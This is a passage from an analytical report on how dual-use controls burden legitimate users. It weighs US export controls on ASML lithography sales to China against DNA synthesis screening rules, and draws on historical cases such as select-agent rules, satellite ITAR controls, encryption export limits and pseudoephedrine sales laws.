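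The Dutch have a financial reason to object. IO+ reports estimates of $1 billion to $1.5 billion in lost servicing revenue for ASML, and up to $9 billion if it lost all its Chinese sales. But in October ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival technology. That argument suits Washington better, because few legislators there have reason to care about a Dutch company's profits. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, answers that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out anyway.

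Benson and Linafelter argue more directly that the controls would hurt harmless users. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML equipment, so cutting them off would worsen a memory shortage. Memory prices had already risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and consumers and data centres would then pay even more. Legislators kept both companies in the bill, though this concern may have helped soften the servicing rule.

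Japan's resistance has been quieter. According to CSIS, Japan and the Netherlands restricted their toolmakers discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation, and both prefer multilateral agreements. Both countries imposed national controls on immersion machines in 2023, so Benson and Linafelter seem to go too far in claiming that neither can control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on dual-use exports. Their point that new controls would need slow legislative work is more convincing, because the MATCH Act gives allies only a few months.

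Both sides use the same history to predict how allies will respond. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) notes that the Netherlands began licensing some immersion machines after the United States had restricted them itself, so threats appear to work. Amuse on X credits the flexibility of American negotiators, who could return licensing to the Dutch once they aligned their rules, and argues that the MATCH Act would remove that flexibility. This objection is about presidential power and is not based on the burden on legitimate users.

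Lobbying can defeat a control when the firm has the right allies. In 2025 Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, campaigned with White House support against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The campaign gained Nvidia a year, after which Banks's new bill on AI chips was in the defence package alongside the MATCH Act. ASML has the support of the Dutch government, which has no votes in Congress.

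### Chinese retaliation

China has tried to make the controls expensive for the countries that impose them. It has restricted exports of critical minerals, and in April 2026 it issued its Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, effective immediately. Benson and Linafelter explain that the regulations combine existing tools, such as export controls and measures against foreign sanctions, into one framework. IO+ reports that foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions face heavy penalties under Chinese decrees adopted in 2026.

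If ASML had a contract to maintain a machine in Shanghai and American officials refused permission, ASML would have to break either American rules or Chinese ones. A licence requirement therefore reduces ASML's risk only if officials approve most applications.

Retaliation can also turn people against a control that had not harmed them. When China stopped Nexperia's exports in 2025, the shortage affected Honda's plants in North America, whose workers had no stake in Chinese chipmaking. Benson and Linafelter trace the Dutch intervention at Nexperia partly to American pressure over the rule on affiliates, which Trump later suspended. The timing suggests that Chinese pressure can win concessions, although the wider trade talks might have led to the suspension anyway. But the April regulations have not stopped the MATCH Act from advancing.

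### Which objections changed the rules

| Objection or setback | Was cost to legitimate users a stated reason? | Effect on the control |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's veto, 2021 | Partly, since he objected to early fees | Delayed a California mandate by five years |
| Withdrawal of the 2024 framework | No clear sign of it | 18 months of uncertainty, then a stricter policy |
| House preference for voluntary standards | Partly, as a defence of innovation | The House passed a voluntary bill, and the mandate is still pending |
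| Changes to AB 1864 | Probably, though no objector is on record | Clause protecting customers and a one-year delay for some duties |
| Suspension of the affiliates rule, 2025 | No, it was part of a bargain with China | One-year pause |
| Dutch and ASML campaign, 2026 | Partly, alongside the risk of Chinese competition | Possibly the softer servicing rule |
| Warnings about memory prices, 2026 | Yes | CXMT and YMTC stayed in the bill |

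Opponents of either control rarely gave the burden on legitimate users as their main reason. When the burden did matter, it usually led to an exemption or a delay. A new president's priorities caused the two biggest interruptions, the withdrawal of the screening framework and the pause in chip controls.

People don't always state their real reasons. ASML would have a financial interest in defeating the MATCH Act even if it never mentioned its sales. But the heavy losses still haven't led to a repeal, which is evidence against the idea that lobbying soon ends a burdensome control.

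### Why the heavier control expanded

Companies' willingness to comply without a law explains part of the puzzle. Screening costs a DNA company perhaps a euro or so per order, and the leading companies did it voluntarily. ASML would be very unlikely to give up billions of euros in sales at a government's request. When the burden is light, a voluntary system can work well enough for legislators to postpone a mandate, but a heavy control works only if it is compulsory.

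The two controls also rest on different legal powers. American law already lets the president restrict exports, so officials could act in 2022 without a new statute. For DNA orders, the White House has relied on conditions attached to federal money, which don't apply to privately funded buyers. Hopkins lists limits on jurisdiction and gridlock in Congress among the obstacles to screening policy. These legal powers probably explain much of the difference between the two controls before 2026, but less of what happened that year, when both needed Congress. The MATCH Act reached the final defence bill within about eight months, while supporters of the older S. 3741 were looking to the next Congress.

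The MATCH Act is easier for American politicians to support because many of the people it would burden live in China or the Netherlands and can't vote in American elections. The Dutch government, which is accountable to ASML's employees, is fighting the bill. But foreigners' lack of a vote can't fully explain the support for export controls, because earlier controls cost American companies a great deal and the United States still expanded them.

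The perceived vividness of the threat has clearly affected support for screening. The cost of checking an order changed little between 2023 and 2026, but support grew from two Democratic cosponsors to bipartisan bills, a unanimous final vote in California's Assembly and a letter from the heads of the largest AI companies. The main change was a growing fear that AI would help people make biological weapons. AI companies also became active supporters, so their influence is hard to separate from the effect of that fear.

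The rivalry with China probably explains most of the contrast in 2026. Legislators who see China's whole chip industry as the danger don't count a Chinese plant's losses as collateral burden. DNA screening doesn't target a rival state, and the people it delays include vaccine researchers. But support that depends on a rivalry can weaken when relations improve, as the pause in chip controls during the trade talks suggests. The MATCH Act's sponsors want to write the controls into law partly so that no president can trade them away.

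## Whether the burden drives evasion

Export controls have led Chinese plants to buy foreign machines early and to try Chinese tools they used to reject. Many of these plants make ordinary chips, so the burden on legitimate users explains part of this behaviour. It doesn't explain why China wants its own lithography machines, since the government set that goal before the controls existed. In DNA synthesis, suppliers have more reason to avoid screening than their customers do, and there is little evidence that researchers choose a supplier because it doesn't screen orders.

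### Buying machines before a ban

By early 2026 Chinese chipmakers had received about 343 of ASML's immersion machines, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), a Russian news report of an American think tank's count. About 270 were the NXT:1980i, one of the older models. Chinese plants imported about 90 of that model in 2024 and 89 in 2025, over half of all their immersion machines, for more than $13 billion. China's share of ASML's immersion shipments rose from 26% in 2022 to between 60% and 70% from early 2024 to early 2026.

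Chinese firms stockpiled equipment partly because they feared stricter rules. The US government had said it would update its controls every year. CSIS reports that in August 2024 an executive at the toolmaker Lam Research described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms had about two years to stockpile before the Dutch government extended its controls in September 2024.

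These purchases were legal. If the count for 2025 is right, Dutch officials must have approved those machines, because the NXT:1980i already needed a licence by then.

Most of the machines were probably bought to print ordinary chips, since a few could print all of Huawei's accelerators. A car-chip plant that expects a ban has good reason to buy early, and in that case the expected burden explains the purchase. But the plant could later switch the machine to advanced chips, so harmless buyers acting out of caution have also increased the capacity available to a dangerous user.

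The size of the stockpile is still a poor measure of the burden, because state plans also drove the buying. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that state-owned enterprises accounted for most of the Chinese revenue of the big toolmakers in 2024. These enterprises' share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue had more than doubled since 2022. A state-owned plant might have expanded just as fast without the prospect of a ban.

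### Getting more out of older machines

In 2022 SMIC made and sold 7 nm chips with repeated exposures on immersion machines, which is expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese plants need 1.5 to 2 times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC, and they cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's 7 nm wafers have about twice the defect density of TSMC's comparable or newer wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

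A plant with access to EUV would be unlikely to accept these penalties, so the ban explains why SMIC uses this method. Sales of phone processors have helped SMIC pay for the method and given it practice on a process it also uses for accelerators. However, Huawei would have moved its phone processors to SMIC even if lithography machines had been freely available, because it had lost access to TSMC.

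In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted software that helps adapt immersion machines for repeated exposures. Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for this, according to Fedasiuk and Torres.

Huawei is also trying to get more from each chip through design techniques such as Logic Folding, which shortens signal paths and packs transistors more densely. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that a phone launched on 1 October 2026 uses Logic Folding, and that Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

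### Buying through other firms

The House committee says Chinese chipmakers are "aggressively acquiring" deep ultraviolet machines that the rules deny only to listed firms. An order from an unlisted plant may be innocent, but it becomes evasion if the machine or its output goes to a listed firm.

There is better evidence of disguised buying in China's EUV project. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the project who said its engineers salvage parts from older ASML machines and buy other parts second-hand, sometimes through networks of intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. One of them and another source said the prototype contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Reuters also found listings showing that auctions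 in China sold older ASML equipment as recently as October 2025.

The buyer here was a secret state project, so it would presumably have hidden its identity even if every car-chip plant in China had kept full access to foreign machines.

Two known cases of alleged theft from ASML also don't involve makers of ordinary chips breaking the law to get machines. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support. The lithography controls can't have caused his alleged conduct, which came before the judgment, because the Dutch government didn't block an EUV sale until 2019. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC, citing anonymous ASML employees, reported that another employee had stolen secrets and was now working for Huawei.

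### China's own lithography machines

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese toolmaking comes from people who would not give their names.

| Development | Reported in | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An EUV prototype in Shenzhen generates light but has made no working chips | December 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| Chinese officials require at least half the tools in new capacity to be Chinese | December 2025 | Three unnamed people |
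| A Shanghai company has begun producing immersion machines | July 2026 | Two unnamed people |
| Samsung and SK Hynix are testing Chinese etching tools | August 2026 | Three unnamed people; Samsung denies it |
| China is developing EUV machines | October 2026 | Richard Yu of Huawei, on the record |

Reuters' sources said a team of former ASML engineers finished the EUV prototype in early 2025. It is many times larger than ASML's machine, and its optics are still crude because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still made no chips in August 2026. Yu's confirmation, also covered in WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer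 EUV-Lithografie* (2026), included no date for a finished machine.

China's immersion machines are closer to ordinary use. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making them, and ASML's shares fell 8% that day, according to Euronext. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reports targets of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with some critical parts still coming from Japan.

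If the company meets both targets, China will have 25 new machines by the end of 2027, compared with the 343 it has bought from ASML. The 20 planned for 2027 would replace less than a quarter of what Chinese plants bought from ASML in 2025, and they may not be as good. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* compares the best Chinese machine, made by Yuliangsheng, to a model ASML designed in 2008.

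Chinese companies have done much better with other kinds of tools. They made about 35% of the tools installed in plants in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Their share is lower by value, at about 23% of what Chinese companies spent on new equipment (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). Both figures are well above the 9.6% of spending that CSIS calculated for 2023, although another estimate at the time was 15%. The memory maker YMTC plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth plant from Chinese suppliers (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*).

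### Did the controls give Chinese toolmakers their customers?

Critics of the controls argue that they pushed Chinese chipmakers towards domestic equipment. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that plants such as SMIC's used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" (*China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025). The former employee said the plants had no choice after the American restrictions of 2023. Naura's revenue rose 30% in the first half of 2025, and its smaller rival AMEC's rose 44%.

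Subsidies alone might not have persuaded Chinese chip plants to try domestic tools. A toolmaker improves a new machine by running it in a working plant and fixing whatever goes wrong, but a plant manager with a reliable American tool has little reason to volunteer. By removing the American tool, the controls may have given Chinese toolmakers the test sites that their government had found hard to buy for them.

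Gregory Allen of CSIS disagrees. China's 2006 science plan already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and its 2015 roadmap called for Chinese companies to produce immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. A state fund invested in the chip toolmaker AMEC in 2015. Allen also notes that China built strong electric car and solar cell industries without American export controls. He quotes a Chinese state newspaper's report that more than 95% of the parts in the cars Tesla makes in Shanghai are local.

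These examples show that China can localise an industry without export controls, but not that controls have no effect when an industry is harder to master. One of Allen's examples is that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

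Allen's data on research spending are more persuasive. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that growth slowed either because the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise, or because Chinese plants stocked up on so much foreign equipment that they needed less from local suppliers. If the second explanation is right, buying ASML's machines early took customers away from ASML's Chinese rivals, at least for a while.

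He accepts that the controls increased China's desire to replace foreign tools. In April 2018 the United States barred sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The next year YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from YMTC's supply chain. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so the company was reacting to a burden it expected.

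China's progress in lithography is not ahead of the 2015 plan. The first Chinese immersion machines for regular sale are more than a year late, and EUV will be on time only if everything goes well. Reuters' sources on the EUV project said export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years. The targets may have been unrealistic from the start, so missing them is only weak evidence that the controls worked.

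### A quota on harmless plants

China now also presses the same plants to buy domestic equipment. According to Reuters' sources, a chipmaker seeking state approval to build or expand must show through its purchasing tenders that at least half of its equipment will be Chinese. The rule is unpublished. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where suitable Chinese tools may not exist.

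The quota therefore falls most heavily on plants that make mature chips, many of which could still buy American, Japanese or European tools. A plant that makes washing-machine chips and orders a Naura etcher in 2026 may be complying with China's quota rather than evading US export controls. One of the sources said the quota had forced Naura to improve its technology faster, and critics of the export controls say those controls have the same effect.

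Without the controls, Chinese officials might have imposed the quota later or not at all. But once the quota applies, easing the controls on harmless plants would not bring all of those plants' orders back to foreign suppliers.

A quota can do little in lithography, where there are almost no Chinese machines to buy. State-affiliated organisations placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan, or $120 million. Chinese plants spent an average of more than $6.5 billion a year on the NXT:1980i alone in 2024 and 2025.

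### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Researchers could compare tools that the controls cover with similar tools that they don't:

effect of the controls ≈ rise in Chinese share of restricted tools − rise in Chinese share of similar unrestricted tools

Suppose the Chinese share of restricted tools rose from 10% to 30% over three years, while the Chinese share of unrestricted tools rose from 10% to 22%. Industrial policy, lower prices and better engineering would affect both groups, so they could account for 12 percentage points of the rise in restricted tools. The remaining 8 points would be the estimated effect of the controls.

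The comparison would have to stop before the quota began to affect purchases. It would also have to match tools by how hard they are to make, because governments restrict the tools that are hardest to copy. Chinese companies now supply roughly half of the domestic market for cleaning and photoresist-removal equipment but very little of the market for lithography machines, which are much harder to make. Without matching, that gap could be mistaken for evidence that controls prevent substitution. The comparison could also underestimate how much controls drive substitution, because a chipmaker that fears future controls, as YMTC did in 2019, may replace unrestricted tools as well.

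Foreign-owned plants offer a clearer test because their owners don't share Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency. Reuters reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that Samsung and SK Hynix began testing AMEC's etching tools around 2024 for their plants in China. Its sources said the companies feared that the United States might stop them from importing new tools and later from repairing old ones. Neither company has decided to use the Chinese tools more widely. Samsung says it has not tested them for its Chinese plant or considered doing so.

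If the reports are right, this is the clearest case of a burden on legitimate users giving a Chinese supplier an opportunity. Price could also be a motive, since Chinese tools can cost 20% to 30% less than comparable foreign ones, but a lower price would be just as attractive in South Korea. If the companies buy AMEC's tools for their Chinese plants but not for similar plants at home, fear of the controls is a more likely reason than price, although pressure from Chinese officials could have the same effect.

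### Do researchers look for suppliers that ask no questions?

Slow service, high prices or questions about an order might each lead a researcher to leave a DNA company that screens. Only a researcher who leaves because of the questions is deliberately trying to avoid screening. A customer who chooses a supplier on price alone may never find out whether it screens.

Price and speed seem more likely motives for most customers. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 when a human reviewer did the work and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene costs between $70 and $210. If a company recovered the $14.04 from a new customer's first order, a $70 gene would cost 20% more, which a small laboratory might notice. With the AI-assisted check, the increase would be under 2%. Later orders need not cost more in either case.

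Suppliers gain more from skipping checks than customers do. But neither Gammack nor IFP gives figures for how many orders suppliers that skip checks win, and both want mandatory screening. Sales records from before and after a company began screening would show whether customers left.

A 2026 study in *Nature Communications* reported test purchases from 38 suppliers, most of which filled orders that screening should have stopped. The results can't show why ordinary researchers choose suppliers with weak checks, because the buyers were testing the system.

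Some customers prefer a supplier that screens. At least one German company told IFP that it had adopted a premium screening tool because customers needed a screened supplier to qualify for American research grants. For those customers, using a supplier that didn't screen would have been the greater burden. NSTM-6 should strengthen this preference among federally funded laboratories, but privately funded start-ups don't have the same incentive.

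### Why laboratories buy benchtop synthesizers

IFP says few laboratories own a benchtop synthesizer so far. It gives no figures on why they buy one, but simple arithmetic suggests that avoiding screening delays is rarely the main reason.

Suppose a gene takes ten working days to arrive by post and two to make on a machine in the laboratory. The machine saves eight days per gene even without screening. If a DNA company also holds 0.86% of orders for two days, as in SecureDNA's sample of potential matches, the machine saves another 0.017 days on average. Screening would then account for about 0.2% of the time saved.

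A virology laboratory might have half of its orders held for screening. Avoiding those holds by using its own DNA synthesizer would save an average of one day per gene, or 11% of the total time the machine saved. That could influence the decision to buy one, especially if the laboratory also disliked answering questions about its orders, but faster delivery would still be the main attraction.

NSTM-6 will soon provide a better test, because it requires authorisation for each job only on new machines. If buyers start paying extra for used machines that do the same work as new ones, some evidently want to avoid the checks. They may still have harmless reasons, such as keeping an unpublished design secret.

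### How harmless customers make evasion easier for dangerous ones

Reducing the burden of a control can reduce the number of people who avoid it, but not among those it was designed to stop. A researcher who avoids screening to save time will usually comply once it is quick, but someone who wants to build a weapon will still avoid it, because a quick check can also lead to a report to the authorities.

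Reducing the burden may still make evasion harder for the dangerous few, because they depend on suppliers that harmless customers keep in business. Suppose customers place a million DNA orders a year at $100 each, and a fifth of the orders go unscreened, as experts told Hovde and colleagues. Suppliers would then earn $20 million a year from unscreened orders. A malicious customer contributes perhaps $100 of that, which is far too little to support a company. The rest comes from harmless customers, even if none of them chose these suppliers to avoid questions.

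How much this matters depends on how many suppliers screen. Staff at the donor Sentinel Bio, writing for IFP, modelled a buyer who keeps trying different suppliers. Raising the share that screen from 10% to 20% made hardly any difference, but the benefit grew quickly above 50% to 60%. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen and would keep buyers uncertain about which ones do, so that anyone with bad intentions has to risk being caught. They warn against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The list that NSTM-6 creates will help laboratories comply but also remove some of that uncertainty.

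The same DNA customers would be easy to win back. Cheaper checks would give the supplier less reason to skip them, and a mandate would stop its competitors from gaining by skipping them. Allen thinks nothing comparable would work for Chinese chip tools, because no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its goal. He argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, including Chinese investment in substitutes, with far fewer of the benefits.

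That argument is convincing for SMIC and Huawei but less so for the Korean memory makers. They would have much less reason to test AMEC's tools if they could count on importing and repairing American ones for the next ten years. If they become AMEC's customers instead, AMEC will gain income, experience and an endorsement from plants with no military purpose, and it can use all three to improve the tools it sells to YMTC.

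## What earlier controls on dual-use goods show

Many of the consequences of screening and lithography controls are still unknown, because NSTM-6 has yet to take full effect and the MATCH Act is not yet law. Four older American controls have track records. The government tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens after 2001, treated commercial satellites as munitions from 1999, limited exports of strong encryption until 2000, and has restricted sales of a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine since the mid-2000s. It later relaxed the export controls on satellites and encryption but kept the domestic controls on pathogens and the cold medicine.

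### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security* that the supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris faxed it a forged letterhead with his home address. The supplier shipped the vials and became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain that they were late. No law stopped him from owning the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

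Congress responded in 1996 with a law under which laboratories had to register before they shipped or received listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the registration requirement to anyone who possessed a select agent and added background checks and security requirements. By the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities had registered, and over 13,000 people had approval to work with the agents.

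In a 2010 *PNAS* paper, Dias, Casman and colleagues estimated the burden on research by dividing the number of papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus by the research money awarded. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
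| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost per paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Even those figures may be too high. Morse objects that the study didn't account for the kind of research the money paid for, or for the rising prices of laboratory animals and high-containment animal experiments. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The comparison with *Klebsiella* may correct for salaries but not for high containment, which most *Klebsiella* work doesn't need. These objections are reasonable, although Morse is hardly neutral. He worked for the CDC, which enforces the rules, and co-chaired the committee that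 drafted the original framework.

Researchers' own accounts suggest that the controls did burden them. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some told Casman their work took twice as long because of paperwork. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that getting clearance for a top-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one, though the Army had also added its own rules. Morse cites surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research money for security upgrades.

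These scientists already had an organisation, the American Society for Microbiology, which asked more than 11,000 members for comments on the 1996 proposal. Officials included many of the suggestions in the final rule. Later complaints that the rules treated mild and deadly agents alike led to a 2010 order creating a top tier, to which officials assigned 13 agents. But the change mostly meant stricter security for those agents. *Trimming tiers* (2025) still discussed ways to make some select agents less dangerous so that they might need less regulation.

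The researchers never pushed for repeal. In one survey 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, although the survey may have missed scientists who had left the field because of the rules. Federal funding probably also made the rules easier to accept. It grew so much after 2001 that the number of papers rose and new scientists entered the field, even though each paper cost more. The government was in effect compensating the people it burdened, as Oye and Maxwell recommended for environmental rules. The programme is still in force, and in 2024 it was the only federal oversight of laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

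Some laboratories gave up material instead of evading the rules. The Scientist reported that laboratories that had once sent a researcher samples of the Valley fever fungus were destroying their samples because of the new requirements. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved theft. Those reports don't cover agents that someone holds in secret, and a trained person can isolate many select agents from nature without a supplier.

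### Satellites on the munitions list

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite failed. Two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped the Chinese find the causes of this failure and an earlier one, and members of Congress feared that the advice would improve China's missiles. Congress then put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons, so from 1999 a company needed a weapons licence even to sell a television satellite to an ally.

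The first large official survey was the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which used answers from 202 of the 274 space businesses the Commerce Department contacted. These businesses reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of ITAR between 2003 and 2006, or about $588 million a year. Compliance cost the industry another $49 million a year and burdened small suppliers most.

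Officials denied fewer than 1% of the applications, so the companies lost sales mainly because licences took so long. A count of refusals would therefore have missed most of the burden. A DNA company or a toolmaker can also lose a customer through a slow approval, just as it can through a refusal.

The businesses estimated their own losses and wanted looser rules, so they had reason to guess high. In a later survey of 3,780 organisations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), respondents reported losses of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012, or at most $500 million a year. According to Breaking Defense, the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated $21 billion in lost manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year.

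Critics of the rule mostly pointed to America's falling share of the world market, but the size of the fall depends on the measure.

| Measure of US market share | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue, official surveys | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Satellite manufacturing, trade association | 65% | As low as 30% |
| Orders for commercial communications satellites | About 80% in the late 1990s | About 50% in 2000 |

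The trade association's figures come from SatNews (2012), and the order figures come from Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that the rule gets too much of the blame. While satellites were still under ITAR, the American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, higher than before the rule. The low years also followed the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. The statistics record revenue when a satellite is launched, often three or more years after the order, so many satellites in the 1996–98 baseline were ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied.

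The recovery is Hoffner's best evidence, because a rule that crippled the industry should have kept its share down. His point about timing is weaker. If satellites take three years to build, those launched from 2002 to 2005 were ordered from 1999 to 2002, just after the rule began. Orders, which don't have this delay, fell in 2000. But the telecoms crash happened in the same years, and shares swing widely in such a small market. If customers order 25 large satellites in a year, five orders that go to European companies instead of American ones reduce the American share by 20 percentage points. American companies probably lost some sales because of the rule, but we can't tell how many from market shares.

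European companies also saw demand for satellites that avoided the American rules, but they struggled to build them. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space, and later its successor Thales Alenia Space, advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, supposedly built without American parts and therefore not subject to American export rules. In the 2014 survey, 223 organisations said export controls had encouraged foreign companies to offer such products. Hoffner replies that the first of these satellites was launched only in 2005, so they can hardly explain the earlier fall in the American share, and that Thales had abandoned the line by 2013. The State Department also found that Thales's most profitable "ITAR-free" model contained American parts for which the suppliers had not obtained licences.

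The companies that lost sales were well organised. The Aerospace Industries Association published surveys of lost sales, and the Satellite Industry Association filed comments on the proposed replacement rules. In December 2012 the aerospace association told Congress that the rule was a "self-imposed burden" that threatened national security as well as business. Weeks later, President Obama signed the 2013 defence act, which repealed the 1999 requirement (Office of Space Commerce, *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*). Most of the change took effect in November 2014.

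Hoffner thinks falling defence budgets did more than "ITAR-free" satellites to get the rule relaxed, because the government needed commercial sales to support its suppliers. He adds that Congress was able to relax the rule because it kept the ban on sales to China. Lobbying may therefore have helped to end a burdensome control, but only after about 14 years and only for customers Congress didn't fear.

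### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s American companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

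The limit was meant to keep foreign communications readable for American intelligence agencies, but it burdened software companies and their customers. Foreign banks and shoppers got weak security, and so did some Americans, because maintaining two versions of a program was expensive. In 1996 a National Research Council committee judged it plausible that the limit caused at least a few hundred million dollars in lost sales a year. The losses were hard to measure because customers who wanted strong encryption might never have asked an American company for a price.

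Software companies and civil liberties groups campaigned together against limits on encryption exports, and in 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives co-sponsored a bill to relax them. The bill never became law, but in January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. It kept the ban on exports to embargoed countries.

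Foreign alternatives spread quickly. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The count includes both weak and strong products, and it doesn't show how many existed because of the American limits, since foreign companies would have written some anyway. But it undermined the case for the control, because foreign buyers could get strong encryption without American help. Programmers could also copy and share encryption software almost for free. In the earlier model of workarounds, the fixed cost was so low that a few users were enough to make evasion worthwhile.

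### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and a main ingredient of methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of medicines that contain it, and a federal law followed in 2006. Shops had to keep these medicines out of customers' reach, and most states also required buyers to show identification. A typical limit was 9 grams in 30 days. An adult taking the usual maximum dose of 240 milligrams a day needs 7.2 grams over that period, so nearly everyone buying for one person could still get enough.

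*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2014) estimates the effect of these laws using their staggered dates. Police were finding fewer drug laboratories across the country even before the laws began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the laws' effect. The paper instead compares changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes in other states during the same months, allowing for each state's own trend.

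| Outcome | Estimated effect of the laws |
|---|---|
| Laboratories that police discovered | −36% (about 5 fewer a month in each state, from 13.9) |
| Estimated production capacity in the state | −26% |
| Price per gram | No significant change |
| Purity | No fall, and possibly a small rise |
| Positive drug tests at work and in hospital | No significant change |
| Arrests for sale or possession | No clear change |

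The laws mostly closed small laboratories, while large producers, many of them in Mexico, kept supplying the market. Methamphetamine seizures at the south-western border rose by 19% between 2004 and 2006, and Mexican police seized 35% more laboratories. These increases fit a shift to imports, but better policing could explain part of them.

Police records miss undiscovered laboratories, and the new sales logs may have helped police find more. The researchers calculate that if half of all laboratories had closed while the chance of discovery rose by a tenth, the recorded count would have fallen by only 45%, so the true effect may be larger than 36%. Several national retail chains also planned to adopt the restrictions everywhere in mid-2005, before some states required them, which would hide part of the effect on drug use. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the 22 states that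 had acted earlier and got similar results. But their workplace drug test data ended in April 2006, so they could not follow the last states to act for a full year.

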